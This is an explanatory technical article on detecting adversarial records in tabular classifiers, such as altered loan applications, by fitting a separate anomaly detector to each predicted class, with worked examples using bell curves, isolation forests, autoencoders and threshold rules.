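# Class-conditional anomaly detection for adversarial samples in tabular data

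## What is an adversarial record, and how could an anomaly detector catch it?

Class-conditional anomaly detection is a defence for classifiers that work on tables. A classifier is a program that has learned from past cases to sort new ones into classes. It might sort loan applications into "approve" and "reject", or intensive-care patients into likely survivors and likely deaths. Each case is one row of the table, called a record, and each column is a feature, either a number (income) or a category (the purpose of the loan). Someone who wants a particular answer can change a few values in a record until the classifier gives it. The defence compares the record with genuine records of the class the classifier assigned, and flags it if it looks out of place among them. For example, an approved loan application should look like other applications that deserved approval.

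Research on fooling classifiers developed mainly around images, and work on tables came later. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani et al., 2025) reviewed 53 papers with 61 distinct attacks on tabular classifiers, the earliest from 2018.

### A loan application

Take an applicant whose honest record would lead to rejection, and who overstates one number. The figures are invented.

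| Feature | Kind | Honest record | Altered record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual income (dollars) | editable | 52,000 | 60,000 |
| Purpose of the loan | editable | debt consolidation | debt consolidation |
| Monthly debt payments (dollars) | immutable | 1,300 | 1,300 |
| Past bankruptcies | immutable | 1 | 1 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | dependent | 30% | 30% |

Income and purpose are editable because the applicant types them in. The lender gets the debt payments and the bankruptcy from a credit bureau, so they are immutable, meaning the attacker cannot change them. The ratio is a dependent feature, one whose value follows from others, though in this example the applicant also enters it on the form. *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain* (Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues, 2024), the study that tests per-class detection most directly, gives the example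 of body mass index, which follows from height and weight.

Which features are editable and which are immutable is a judgement about the application. Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, attacked classifiers built on 396,030 loans from the US platform Lending Club. They let the attacker edit six features: income, debt-to-income ratio, revolving balance (what the applicant owes on credit cards and similar accounts), the share of available credit in use, loan purpose and zip code. In the three tables that Itzhakev and colleagues used, the number of features the attacker could edit ranged from 9 out of 23 to 109 out of 115.

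The lender's classifier is a tree ensemble. Each decision tree puts a record through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as "is income below 55,000?", until it reaches a leaf, an end point that holds a number. The ensemble adds up the numbers from all its trees and approves the loan if the total exceeds a cut-off, commonly zero. Records with incomes of 54,999 and 55,001 can land in different leaves, and a modest change that crosses such thresholds in many trees at once can push the total over the cut-off. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, found tree ensembles the most brittle of the models they compared, though they tested images of handwritten digits, not loans. Lenders now have other options, and *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes a neural network that advances the performance frontier on a benchmark of 51 tables where tree ensembles also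 compete. This example uses a tree ensemble because Itzhakev and colleagues attacked tree-based classifiers.

### When a wrong answer is an attack

An adversarial record is one that somebody has altered to make the classifier give it the wrong class. Its original class is its true class before the alteration (here "reject"), and its predicted class is the one the classifier returns for the altered version ("approve"). A benign record is one that nobody has altered to fool the classifier, whatever its class.

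The usual formal definition starts with a record x, its true class y and a classifier f. An altered record x′ is adversarial if f(x′) ≠ y and the distance between x and x′ is below some small limit ε. *Adversarial Example Detection in Deployed Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2022) also requires that f classify x correctly, which excludes mistakes the classifier would have made anyway. The distance limit comes from image research and is poorly suited to tabular data.

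Classifiers often make mistakes on records that no attacker has altered. On unaltered test records, the neural network that Niewzwaag and colleagues trained recognised 76.5% of the loans that went unpaid and missed the rest. The missed loans are benign records with a wrong predicted class, so a detector of adversarial records does not need to flag them.

A real change is harder to distinguish from an attack. Suppose the applicant gets a raise to 60,000 dollars and reports it. The income figure is the same as in the altered record, but now it is true, and the applicant may have become a better risk. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, call a change in features gaming if it changes the prediction but not the true label, and improvement if it changes both. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) notes that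 much of the older literature treated every such change as manipulation.

Under this test, an applicant who moves card debt to a relative for a month is gaming if the chance of repayment has not changed, even though every number on the form is correct. *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (2022) opens with the example of a bank facing this problem. No detector can tell from the record alone whether the applicant is gaming, because that depends on what causes repayment. In experiments, researchers alter the record themselves and assume the original label still holds. This is usually reasonable, but Dyrmishi and colleagues give a case where it fails. If "employment status" is switched from employed to unemployed, the applicant really is a higher risk, so a classifier that changes its answer to "reject" has made no error.

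### What the attacker knows

An attacker with full access knows the classifier's structure, its settings and the data it was trained on. The US standards institute NIST (2025) calls this a white-box attack and treats it mainly as a worst case for testing. If the classifier is a neural network, the attacker can compute which direction of change to a record raises the chance of approval fastest. This does not work on a tree ensemble, because its output changes in steps rather than smoothly. Kantchelian and colleagues therefore wrote the ensemble as an optimisation problem, with a variable for every test and every leaf, and used a solver to find the nearest record that gets a different class. A loan applicant will rarely have full access, but an employee of the lender might.

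With query access, the attacker can only submit records and read the output, which may be a score or just the verdict. A query-based attack does this repeatedly to improve the record. One well-known method starts from a heavily altered record that already gets approval, then moves it back towards the original in small steps, keeping each step only if the record is still approved. According to NIST, recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. A thousand applications in one name would alarm any lender, but the same attack is easy on a web page that gives instant quotes.

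Other attackers train a substitute classifier on similar data, use their full access to it to craft an adversarial record, and send that record to the real target only once. This is called a transfer attack, and it works because models trained for the same task tend to have overlapping boundaries between the classes. Similar data may be easy to get; the Lending Club loans, for example, are a public download. Itzhakev and colleagues expect attackers who want to avoid notice to prefer transfer attacks. They expect defenders to find query-based attacks practical for testing their own classifier, because they can query it without limit.

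Real attackers may use simpler methods. NIST describes a study in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing web page detector had marked as uncertain, and found that 100 were adversarial. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, without using optimisation. An applicant who rounds up their income is a similar case in tabular data.

### Why the size of a change says little

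Most attack research measures how far an altered record has moved from the original, and takes a small distance as a sign that the change will escape notice. Two measures dominate:

L₀(x, x′) = the number of features i for which xᵢ ≠ x′ᵢ

L₂(x, x′) = √ Σᵢ (x′ᵢ − xᵢ)²

L₀ counts the changed features, and L₂ is the straight-line distance between the original and altered records. L₂ makes some sense for images because all pixels share one scale and a viewer overlooks slight shifts in many of them. In *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, He, Ouyang and colleagues (2024) applied the same attack to a photograph of a koala and to a diabetes patient's record. The koala looked unchanged, but a person could easily spot the changes to the record.

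The first problem with L₂ is that it depends on the units. In the loan example, income rises by 8,000 dollars and L₂ is 8,000. If the applicant also corrects the ratio from 30% to 26%, as the new income requires, L₂ becomes 8,000.001, so the second change barely affects it. If income is measured in thousands of dollars, the two distances become 8 and 8.94, even though the applicant's changes are the same.

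Rescaling the columns helps, but the result depends on the scale chosen. The highest income in the raw Lending Club table is 8,706,582 dollars, so the 8,000-dollar lie is less than a thousandth of the column's range. It is 0.13 of the column's standard deviation, which is about 61,600 dollars. One row with an absurd value can shrink the changes in all the other rows to almost nothing, which is a good reason to remove such rows first, as Niewzwaag and colleagues did.

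Categories have no distances between them, but if loan purposes are numbered 1 to 14, L₂ treats a switch from purpose 2 to purpose 3 as smaller than one from 2 to 9, purely because of the order in which they were listed. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using a scaled straight-line distance for numbers and a count of mismatches for categories. This is a sensible fix, but it still measures how much changed, not whether the new values fit together.

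That last point is the most serious. In the altered record above, L₀ is 1, the lowest value an attack can have, yet the record contradicts itself. Debt payments of 1,300 dollars a month are 26% of an income of 60,000 dollars a year, but the ratio on the form is 30%. Correcting the ratio would make the record harder to catch but would raise both L₀ and L₂, so both measures wrongly rank the inconsistent version as stealthier.

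Researchers have responded with longer lists of criteria. *TabAttackBench* (2025) scores attacks separately on the number of changed features, the distance, the deviation from the original values and the disturbance of sensitive features. He et al. add that immutable features should not change, that values should remain possible and that related features should agree. But a lender trying to detect attacks cannot compute the distances on these lists, because they compare the altered record with the original, which the lender never receives. The lender has only one application and a history of earlier ones.

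### A score, a threshold and two rates

An anomaly detector uses that history to give each incoming record a score s(x) for how unusual it is compared with benign records, and flags the record if the score exceeds a threshold t. Isolation forest, a common method, cuts the data at random values of randomly chosen features and counts how many cuts it takes to separate a record from the rest. Unusual records take fewer cuts. When the detector flags an application, the lender can withhold the automatic decision, as Devos and colleagues propose for any deployed ensemble, and pass the file to a loan officer. This approach assumes that tampering makes a record look less like benign ones, and an attacker who keeps the features consistent is trying to prevent that.

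A detector's performance is described by its detection rate, the share of adversarial records it flags, and its false positive rate, the share of benign records it flags. Suppose a detector receives 50 adversarial and 950 benign applications, and flags 40 of the adversarial ones and 19 of the benign ones. Its detection rate is 40/50, or 80%, and its false positive rate is 19/950, or 2%. Lowering the threshold never reduces either rate. A detection rate quoted without its false positive rate therefore means very little, because a detector that flags every application has a detection rate of 100%.

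The share of records that are adversarial also matters. Suppose the detection rate is still 80% and the false positive rate 2%, but only one application in a thousand is adversarial. Out of 100,000 applications, the detector catches 80 of the 100 adversarial ones and flags 1,998 honest applicants, about 25 for every attacker it catches. Whether a lender can accept a 2% false positive rate depends on how rare attacks are and on what a manual check costs.

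The main alternative is to harden the classifier by adversarial training, which adds altered records with their correct labels to the training data. Niewzwaag and colleagues found that this works well against the attack used in training and closely related attacks, but poorly against random corruption of the values. On two related attacks, their retrained neural network scored 0.952 to 0.959 on the area under the ROC curve, a measure of ranking quality where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The original network scored only 0.903 on clean records, so the retrained network had probably learned, in part, to recognise traces of the attack.

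Hardening also requires the right and the means to retrain the model, and many users of classifiers have neither. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey run jointly with the Financial Conduct Authority, found that outside suppliers provide a third of all AI uses in the sector. The share was 17% in 2022, according to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*. The survey does not show how many firms could retrain the models they bought, but a lender that rents its scoring model will often be unable to. The lender can still run a per-class detector alongside the model, because the detector needs only past benign records with their classes and the class that the model returns for each new record.

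Detectors are convenient, but they can be evaded. NIST cites a study in which two researchers bypassed ten published detection methods, and a later result that detecting adversarial inputs is as hard as building a classifier that resists them.

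## Why can a detector trained on all benign records miss an adversarial one?

The simplest anomaly detector for the lender is a global detector, fitted to all benign applications together, whether they deserved approval or rejection. It may well miss the applicant who overstated their income, because the altered record still looks like an ordinary application that deserves rejection. The record is unusual because the classifier approved it, and a global detector does not use the classifier's decision.

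### Benign data are a mixture

The density p(x) measures how common the feature values x are among benign records. A global detector flags a record if p(x), or some stand-in for it, is too low. Since benign records come from several classes, p(x) is a weighted sum:

p(x) = Σ_c π_c p(x|c)

Here π_c is the share of benign records in class c, and p(x|c) is the class-conditional density, which measures how common x is within that class. If the lender codes "reject" as 0 and "approve" as 1, the sum becomes p(x) = π₀ p(x|0) + π₁ p(x|1).

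Neither term can be negative, so one large term makes the sum large. The overstated income moved the record by 0.13 of a standard deviation in one column and did not change the others. If the original record lay where class 0 is dense, the altered one almost certainly does too. Then p(x|0) is high, which makes p(x) high even if p(x|1) is close to zero. A global detector will catch the record only if the change made it rare in both classes, which could happen because income and debt ratio no longer match.

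Some attacks are designed to produce records with a high p(x). *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (He, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) trains a neural network to compress a record into a short list of numbers and rebuild it from them. The attack alters the compressed version, and the rebuilt record tends to keep the usual relations between features. The paper measures success by the share of adversarial records that are statistically indistinguishable from the input data. This measure compares each record with all classes together, and the network is not given a class to imitate when it rebuilds a record. A record could therefore pass the test and still be unusual for its predicted class.

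### What the predicted class adds

A per-class detector replaces p(x) with p(x|ŷ), where ŷ is the predicted class. Bayes' rule connects the two. The joint density of x and ŷ equals both π_ŷ p(x|ŷ) and p(x) p(ŷ|x). Setting these equal, dividing by π_ŷ and taking logarithms gives

log p(x|ŷ) = log p(x) + log p(ŷ|x) − log π_ŷ

The first term on the right is the global score. The second is the log probability that a record with these values belongs to the predicted class. It is zero if membership is certain and falls without limit as the probability of membership approaches zero.

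The third term corrects for the size of the class. In the intensive-care table that Itzhakev and colleagues used, 7,915 of 83,978 patients died. If the two classes barely overlap, a typical record of a patient who died has about a tenth of the global density of a survivor's record that is equally typical of its class. A global detector is therefore more likely to flag the record of the patient who died, only because deaths are rarer.

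The term p(ŷ|x) comes from a generative model, which the defender fits separately to describe how the records of each class are distributed. It is not the classifier's own confidence, which may be 99% for "approve" because the attack works by raising that number. A per-class test therefore combines the global test with a check of whether the generative model also gives the classifier's label a high probability. The defender does not need to compute p(x) and p(ŷ|x) separately, because any good estimate of p(x|ŷ) already contains both.

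In *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2018) had already compared both tests on images. The first sets a threshold on log p(x). The second sets a separate threshold for each class on log p(x, ŷ), which differs from log p(x|ŷ) only by a constant per class. They illustrated the difference with two classes of points scattered along two crossing rings. Both tests reject points far from both rings, but only the second rejects a point that lies on one ring and has the other ring's label.

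Wang, Miller and Kesidis (2022) add nearly the same two terms in *Anomaly Detection of Adversarial Examples using Class-conditional Generative Adversarial Networks*: the log of a network's estimated probability that an image is real, and the log probability of the predicted class. They justify the sum by assuming the two probabilities are independent. For densities, Bayes' rule gives the corresponding sum without that assumption.

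Detectors that work on the classifier's internal values can fail for the same reason its confidence does. Wang and colleagues show that when an attack makes a classifier label a cat as a dog, the values in the layers nearest the output lie close to those of real dogs. An earlier detector estimated the density of the predicted class from the last layer before the output. *When Not to Classify* (Miller, Wang and Kesidis, 2017) cites a test of this detector on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The attacked image had a higher likelihood than the original in 80% of cases. Comparing records by their own features at least does not carry over the classifier's error.

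A generative model can check a classifier's labels, but it is usually less accurate than the classifier, which is why it doesn't replace it. In *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) trained class-conditional models on CIFAR-10. The best one classified 84% of images correctly, which they describe as far from the state of the art. A weak generative model will often disagree with a correct label, and each strong disagreement can become a false positive. The check is useful only if attacks cause larger disagreements than the model's own mistakes do.

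### An example with two bell curves

Suppose a record is a single number x. Class 0 follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1), class 1 follows N(μ,1), and each makes up half of the benign records. An attacker gets the classifier to return 1 for class 0 records without changing their distribution. With one feature, this works only if the classifier is badly flawed, since a good one would never put a record from the middle of class 0 into class 1. Real tables have dozens of features, and attacks routinely find such flaws in classifiers trained on them.

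A global test whose threshold flags 5% of benign records flags 5% of each class, because the two classes are mirror images of each other. The attacked records have the class 0 distribution, so the test also flags 5% of them, whatever μ is, which is no better than flagging 5% of records at random.

The per-class test flags a record with predicted class 1 if it lies more than 1.96 above or below μ. Of genuine class 1 records, 5% lie that far from μ. An attacked record does so with probability Φ(μ − 1.96) + Φ(−μ − 1.96), where Φ(z) is the share of N(0,1) below z.

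| Distance between the classes, μ | Global test | Per-class test | Best possible test | Error rate of the best classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 50% |
| 1 | 5% | 17% | 26% | 31% |
| 2 | 5% | 52% | 64% | 16% |
| 4 | 5% | 98% | 99% | 2% |

The three middle columns give the share of attacked records that each test flags.

An attacked record at x = 0.5, with μ = 4, has a class 0 density of 0.3521 and a class 1 density of 0.0009, so p(x) is half their sum, 0.1765. The global test flags densities below about 0.052, so the record passes easily. The probability that it belongs to class 1 is 0.00087/0.3529, or about 1 in 404. In natural logarithms, the record compares with one from the middle of class 1 as follows.

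| Term | Attacked record, x = 0.5 | Typical class 1 record, x = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Global score | −1.73 | −1.61 |
| Agreement with the label | −6.00 | 0.00 |
| Correction for class size | +0.69 | +0.69 |
| Per-class score | −7.04 | −0.92 |

The global scores are almost the same, and nearly all the difference comes from the second row. The per-class test flags the attacked record, which is 3.5 standard deviations from the mean of class 1. Only about 1 in 2,150 genuine class 1 records are that far from the mean.

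Two assumptions in this example favour the per-class test. The first is that the attack leaves x unchanged. If the attack moves each record one standard deviation towards class 1, the detection rate at μ = 4 falls from 98% to 85%, and with a move of two standard deviations it falls to 52%.

The other assumption is that every benign record with predicted class 1 belongs to class 1. Suppose instead that the classifier wrongly puts a random tenth of benign class 0 records into class 1. The per-class test flags nearly all of these, and its false positive rate among benign records with predicted class 1 rises from 5% to about 13%. The test cannot distinguish a classifier's mistake on a benign record from an attack, since in both cases the classifier puts a class 0 record into class 1. A lender may be glad to have such mistakes flagged, but reviewing them adds to the loan officers' work.

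The "best possible test" column shows results for a test that also uses the distribution of class 0. It flags a record if p(x|0) is too large relative to p(x|1), and by a standard result in statistics, no other test catches more attacked records at the same false positive rate. The per-class test does slightly worse because half of its false positives are records far above μ, where attacked records almost never occur.

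Miller, Wang and Kesidis had a similar idea for images. They expect an attacked image to be "too atypical" of its predicted class and "too typical" of some other class, presumably the original one. Their detector turns the fitted densities of the two classes into probabilities P, takes the classifier's probabilities Q for the same classes, and computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart they are:

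D(P‖Q) = Σ_c P_c log(P_c / Q_c)

If the classifier is 90% confident of class 1, the divergence is 2.28 for the attacked record at 0.5 and 0.10 for the typical one at 4.

### When the classes overlap

The table also shows how much the gain depends on the distance between the classes. At μ = 1 the per-class test catches 17% of attacked records, and even the best possible test catches only 26%. Many of the attacked records have values that are common in class 1, so no detector can reliably tell them from benign records. At μ = 0 the classes are identical, so the gain is zero.

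In real credit records, the distance between the classes is probably closer to μ = 2 than to μ = 4. The neural network that Niewzwaag and colleagues trained on Lending Club loans had an area under the ROC curve of 0.903. The best classifier for two bell curves gets that score at μ ≈ 1.84, where the per-class test catches about 45% of attacked records. This is a very rough guide, because loans have many features and do not follow bell curves, and a better classifier might separate the classes further.

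Li and colleagues give the same caveat in their example. If a classifier labels an attacked picture of a cat "dog", either log p(x, "dog") is unusually low or the picture is ambiguous. In their two-ring illustration, the ambiguous points lie where the rings cross. Neither density test rejects these points, so detecting them requires another test that rejects uncertain predictions.

Fetaya and colleagues construct a case in which attacks are undetectable even though the generative model is almost perfect. The construction relies on the fact that, with many features, nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to its surface. With 100 features, for example, a ball of radius 1 has less than a ten-thousandth of the volume of a ball of radius 1.1.

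Suppose, for illustration, that class 0 has 99% of its records in the shell and 1% in the inner ball, while class 1 has 0.1% in the inner ball and the rest far away. A record in the inner ball is then ten times as likely to belong to class 0 as to class 1. Suppose also that the model is exact for class 1 but spreads class 0 at uniform density over both regions. This misplaces only about 1% of class 0, but it leaves almost no class 0 probability in the inner ball. Under the model, a record there is about 14 times as likely to belong to class 1 as to class 0.

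An attacker can take almost any class 0 record from the shell and move it by at most 0.1 into the inner ball. The model then labels it class 1, and its likelihood goes up, so no threshold on the density will catch it. The attack works because class 1 has a few records there. This example is artificial and does not show that real tables look like this, but it rules out a general guarantee that a good enough model of each class will expose attacks.

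### When there are many features

Like overlap, features that contain no information about the class weaken the per-class test. For the bell curves with μ = 4, the test catches 98% of the attacked records at a 5% false positive rate. If we add features that follow N(0,1) in both classes and flag records by their squared distance from the mean of class 1, the test catches about 65% with 20 features in total and about 29% with 100, at the same false positive rate.

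The distance between the classes and the agreement term are unchanged, but the global term now varies widely among benign records. Because the per-class score adds the agreement and global terms, a record can be six units short on agreement and still have an unremarkable total.

Images are an extreme case because, as Fetaya and colleagues point out, their log-likelihoods are in the thousands. With ten classes, a gap of about 14 between the right class and the others is enough to give the right class a probability of 99.999%. (They give the gap as 6, which is correct for base-10 logarithms.) When they gave test images the most plausible wrong label, the likelihood dropped by much less than it ordinarily varies between images, so the wrongly labelled images were not outliers. One remedy is to score the agreement term separately instead of only as part of the sum.

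A related problem is that density models of images often give anomalies a higher likelihood than normal data. In one well-known case, a model trained on CIFAR-10 gave photographs of house numbers a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 images in about 94% of comparisons. In *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026) fitted a density model to each of 47 tables and found that the problem was rare. The method's average area under the ROC curve was 0.858, the best of the 14 methods they compared. They attribute the difference between tables and images to tables having weaker correlations between features and fewer features overall. Most of the tables have fewer than 100 features, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072.

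This is good evidence that density models can work on tables. But the anomalies in those tables were ordinary ones that no attacker was trying to hide, and the models were global. The results do not establish how much the agreement term is diluted. Itzhakev and colleagues used tables with 23, 74 and 115 features, so dilution could matter in at least the largest, depending on how many of its features help to separate the classes.

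### Where the idea comes from

Comparing a record with its own class predates research on attacks against tabular classifiers. In *Data Mining for Actionable Knowledge*, He, Xu and Deng trace it to a 2002 paper on "semantic outliers", records that behave differently from the rest of their class but look normal in another class. An adversarial record grouped with its predicted class fits this description fairly well. Related work in 2003 looked for members of one set that deviate from another set, and a 2004 paper generalised both ideas under the name "class outliers". The application there was customer management, which involved no attempts to fool a classifier.

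Song, Wu and colleagues (2007) argued in *Conditional Anomaly Detection* that people soon stop using software that reports too many unremarkable records as anomalies, so the software should use domain knowledge to report the interesting ones. In conditional anomaly detection, some features set the context, and the detector looks for unusual values of the others given that context.

In *Contextual Learning for Anomaly Detection in Tabular Data*, King, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use a separate threshold for each context. For example, a sudden large data transfer is normal for a user who runs backups but suspicious for a database administrator. They explain the advantage with the law of total variance, which splits the variance of the data into the average variance within contexts and the variance between their means. In the bell-curve example with μ = 4, the variance is 1 within classes and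 4 between their means, so a global model has to accommodate a variance of 5 and a per-class model only 1. Their conditional models consistently outperformed global ones across eight datasets.

King and colleagues take the context from the data, whereas a per-class detector takes it from the classifier's answer. The attacker has made that answer wrong, and the detector works because this puts the record in the wrong context.

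Conditional anomaly detection can also work in reverse, looking for labels that are unusual given the features. *Conditional Anomaly Detection with Soft Harmonic Functions* (Valko, Kveton and colleagues, 2026), a recently posted account of much older experiments, does this for medical decisions such as ordering a test. Its target corresponds to the agreement term alone. The method is meant to give low anomaly scores to isolated records, which are far from all others, and to records on the fringe of their class, because neither position is evidence of a wrong label. A per-class density scores both as anomalous.

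One study tested a per-class detector, a one-class support vector machine that draws a boundary around the records of each class. On three artificial datasets with 3% of labels switched, its ranking of records agreed with the true ranking 51% to 59% of the time, where 50% is chance. The study's own method reached 63% to 82%. On hospital records with 9,282 features, judged by clinicians, the per-class detector stayed below 55%. These results do not directly apply to detecting attacks, because the task was to rank records by how doubtful their labels were. However, they suggest that a per-class score can mostly reflect things unrelated to the label.

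Itzhakev and colleagues apply the comparison to adversarial records in tables and call it Class-Specific Anomaly Detection (CSAD). An adversarial record can look normal among benign records in general but anomalous among those of its predicted class. In one place in a preprint version, they state the reverse, that under traditional methods altered records look unusual "within the general data distribution" but normal for the class the classifier assigned. If that were so, a global detector would catch them and a per-class detector would miss them. The sentences that follow in the same passage give the argument correctly, as does the abstract of the journal version.

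## How is a separate detector built for each class?

CSAD does not need a new kind of anomaly detector. The defender can use an ordinary one, and the procedure of Itzhakev and colleagues comes down to five steps:

1. Split the benign training records by true class.
2. Fit one detector to each class, using only that class's records.
3. Score some held-out benign records of each class, meaning records that played no part in the fitting, and use these scores to set that class's threshold.
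4. When a new record arrives, run the classifier to get its predicted class.
5. Score the record with the detector for that class, and flag it if the score exceeds that class's threshold.

The altered loan application therefore goes only to the detector fitted to applications that deserved approval. With ten classes, the defender would need ten detectors, but each record would still pass through only one.

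### The isolation forest

Itzhakev and colleagues tried two detectors, one of which is the isolation forest. *RIFT* (Szalai and Horváth, 2026) describes how the forest makes its random cuts. Each tree starts from a random sample of the records. The algorithm picks a random feature and a random cut between that feature's smallest and largest values in the sample, then divides the records there. It repeats this on each part until the part contains only one record or only identical records, or the tree reaches its maximum depth.

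The path length h(x) is the number of cuts between the top of the tree and the place where x ends up. The forest averages it over all trees and turns it into a score:

s(x) = 2^(−average h(x) / c(ψ))

Here ψ is the number of records in each tree's sample, and c(ψ) is a typical path length for a sample of that size, about 10.2 for 256 records. A record with a typical path length scores 0.5, and one that takes fewer cuts to isolate scores higher.

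With a single feature and no depth limit, the average path length is exactly a sum over the gaps between neighbouring values. Each gap adds its width divided by the distance from the record to the gap's far end. In an example with five approved applicants, the incomes are 60, 70, 80, 90 and 200 thousand dollars. For the highest earner, the sum is 10/140 + 10/130 + 10/120 + 110/110, or 1.23 cuts, which gives a score of 0.72. For the applicant with 80, it is 10/20 + 10/10 + 10/10 + 110/120, or 3.42 cuts, which gives a score of 0.40.

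Itzhakev and colleagues used 100 trees without bootstrapping, so no tree draws the same row twice. They also set max_features "to one", which is ambiguous. In scikit-learn's *IsolationForest*, a common implementation with the same parameter names, the decimal 1.0 gives every tree all the features, while the integer 1 gives each tree a single feature. The decimal is the default and the likelier reading. With the integer, the forest could not detect unusual combinations of values. For example, an income of 60,000 dollars and a debt-to-income ratio of 30% may each be common among approved applicants, and the forest would accept them together even if the applicant's debts made the pair impossible.

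Each cut uses only one feature, even when all the features are available, so it takes several well-placed cuts to isolate a sample in which two ordinary values contradict each other. Itzhakev and colleagues describe the method as better at finding extreme outliers than subtle inconsistencies.

### The autoencoder

The other detector is an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a hidden layer. If the network has seen only applications that deserved approval, it learns how the features of those applications go together, and it should reproduce a different kind of application badly. The anomaly score is the reconstruction error, the average squared difference between the d features of the record and their reconstructed values x̂:

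s(x) = (1/d) Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

Itzhakev and colleagues gave the network one hidden layer of 64 units and trained it for 10 epochs (complete passes through the training records). They used the same design for all three tables, but it suits some better than others. An autoencoder usually has to learn the relations between features because its hidden layer is too narrow to carry every value separately. The table of hateful Twitter users has 115 features, so 64 units force some compression. The intensive-care table has 74, so they force very little. The table of video transmissions has only 23, so the hidden layer is almost three times as wide as the record, and the network could learn to copy any input, including anomalies. Nothing in the design prevents this, although 10 epochs may be too few for the network to copy perfectly.

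When the number of epochs is fixed, the detector for a smaller class also gets fewer training updates. Before any balancing, the two classes in the Twitter table have about 408 and 3,320 training records. With batches of 32 records, for example, 10 epochs would give about 130 updates for the smaller class and about 1,040 for the larger.

### Where to put the threshold

For the autoencoder, Itzhakev and colleagues set each class's threshold two standard deviations above the mean reconstruction error on held-out records of that class. The formula in one preprint version uses 0.5 standard deviations instead. Other work uses the same kind of rule with different multipliers. *Early Fault Detection on CMAPSS with Unsupervised LSTM Autoencoders* (2026) gives 2.5 as an example of a tunable multiplier. *Context-Aware Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection in Maritime Surveillance* (2026) uses 5 and sets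 a separate threshold for each context a ship may be in.

The share of honest applicants' records that falls above such a threshold depends on the shape of the error distribution. The table gives this share for a bell curve, for an exponential distribution (which has a long right tail, as reconstruction errors often do), and for the worst possible distribution.

| Threshold | Bell curve | Exponential | Worst case |
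|---|---|---|---|
| Mean + 0.5 standard deviations | 31% | 22% | 80% |
| Mean + 2 | 2.3% | 5.0% | 20% |
| Mean + 2.5 | 0.6% | 3.0% | 14% |
| Mean + 5 | 0.00003% | 0.25% | 3.8% |

In the later preprint version, the false positive rates for the six classes (two in each table) range from 0.07% to 4.99%. A multiplier of 2 fits these rates much better than 0.5 does.

The same rule therefore flagged very different shares of each class, such as 0.07% of one class and 1.45% of the other in the video table. Extreme records can cause this by raising a class's threshold. If 999 held-out records have errors around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.3, the threshold is 1.6. Adding one record with an error of 100 raises it to 7.4. *User-Based Sequential Modeling with Transformer Encoders for Insider Threat Detection* (2025) rejects thresholds of this sort because they are sensitive to outliers and to the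 shape of the distribution. It instead runs a second anomaly detector, such as an isolation forest, on the reconstruction errors.

A quantile threshold is simpler. The defender chooses a tolerable false positive rate, say 2%, and sets the threshold so that 2% of the held-out scores lie above it. The record with an error of 100 counts as one high score among a thousand, however extreme it is. *A Joint Reconstruction-Triplet Loss Autoencoder Approach Towards Unseen Attack Detection* (2025) uses the 99th percentile of benign errors to detect attacks on vehicle networks, but computes it from the training records. An autoencoder usually reproduces training records a little better than new ones, so a threshold set this way tends to be slightly too low.

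Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, describe a version of the quantile rule that comes with a guarantee. For a new record, count how many of the n held-out records score at least as high, and compute

p = (count + 1) / (n + 1)

If the detector flags the record whenever p is at most 2%, a benign record has at most a 2% chance of being flagged. This holds for any detector and any distribution of scores, provided that the new benign record and the held-out ones are exchangeable, which roughly means that they come from the same source and their order carries no information. A lender whose applicants change during a recession would lose the guarantee until it collected new held-out records.

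### Matching the two detectors

To compare the two detectors fairly, Itzhakev and colleagues measured the autoencoder's false positive rate for each class and adjusted the isolation forest to match. In the intensive-care table, for instance, the autoencoder flagged 3.06% of benign records in one class and 3.58% in the other, so they used those rates as targets for the forest.

They made the adjustment through a parameter called contamination, the share of records that the forest should treat as outliers. In scikit-learn, this parameter sets the cut-off so that the forest flags that share of its own training records. The autoencoder's rate comes from records outside its training set, so the two rates match only approximately. The match is also fragile at very low rates, because 0.07% of the roughly 11,200 test records for the larger video class is only about eight records.

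### What it costs to train

Training one detector per class sounds more expensive than training one for everything, but often it isn't. Suppose that fitting a detector to n records takes time proportional to n^α, where α depends on the method. If n₁, n₂ and so on are the sizes of the k classes, the cost of the per-class detectors relative to one global detector is

Σᵢ nᵢ^α / n^α

If the classes are the same size, each nᵢ is n/k, and the ratio becomes k × (n/k)^α / n^α = k^(1−α). For four classes and a method whose computation grows with the square of the number of records (α = 2), the ratio is 4^(−1), or 0.25. Each of the four detectors handles a quarter of the records and takes a sixteenth of the computation of a single detector trained on all of them, so together they take a quarter.

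The saving is smaller when one class contains most of the records. Itzhakev and colleagues give the example of four classes with 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% of the records, where the ratio is about 0.94. In their Twitter data, with 4,427 users in one class and 544 in the other, it would be 0.81.

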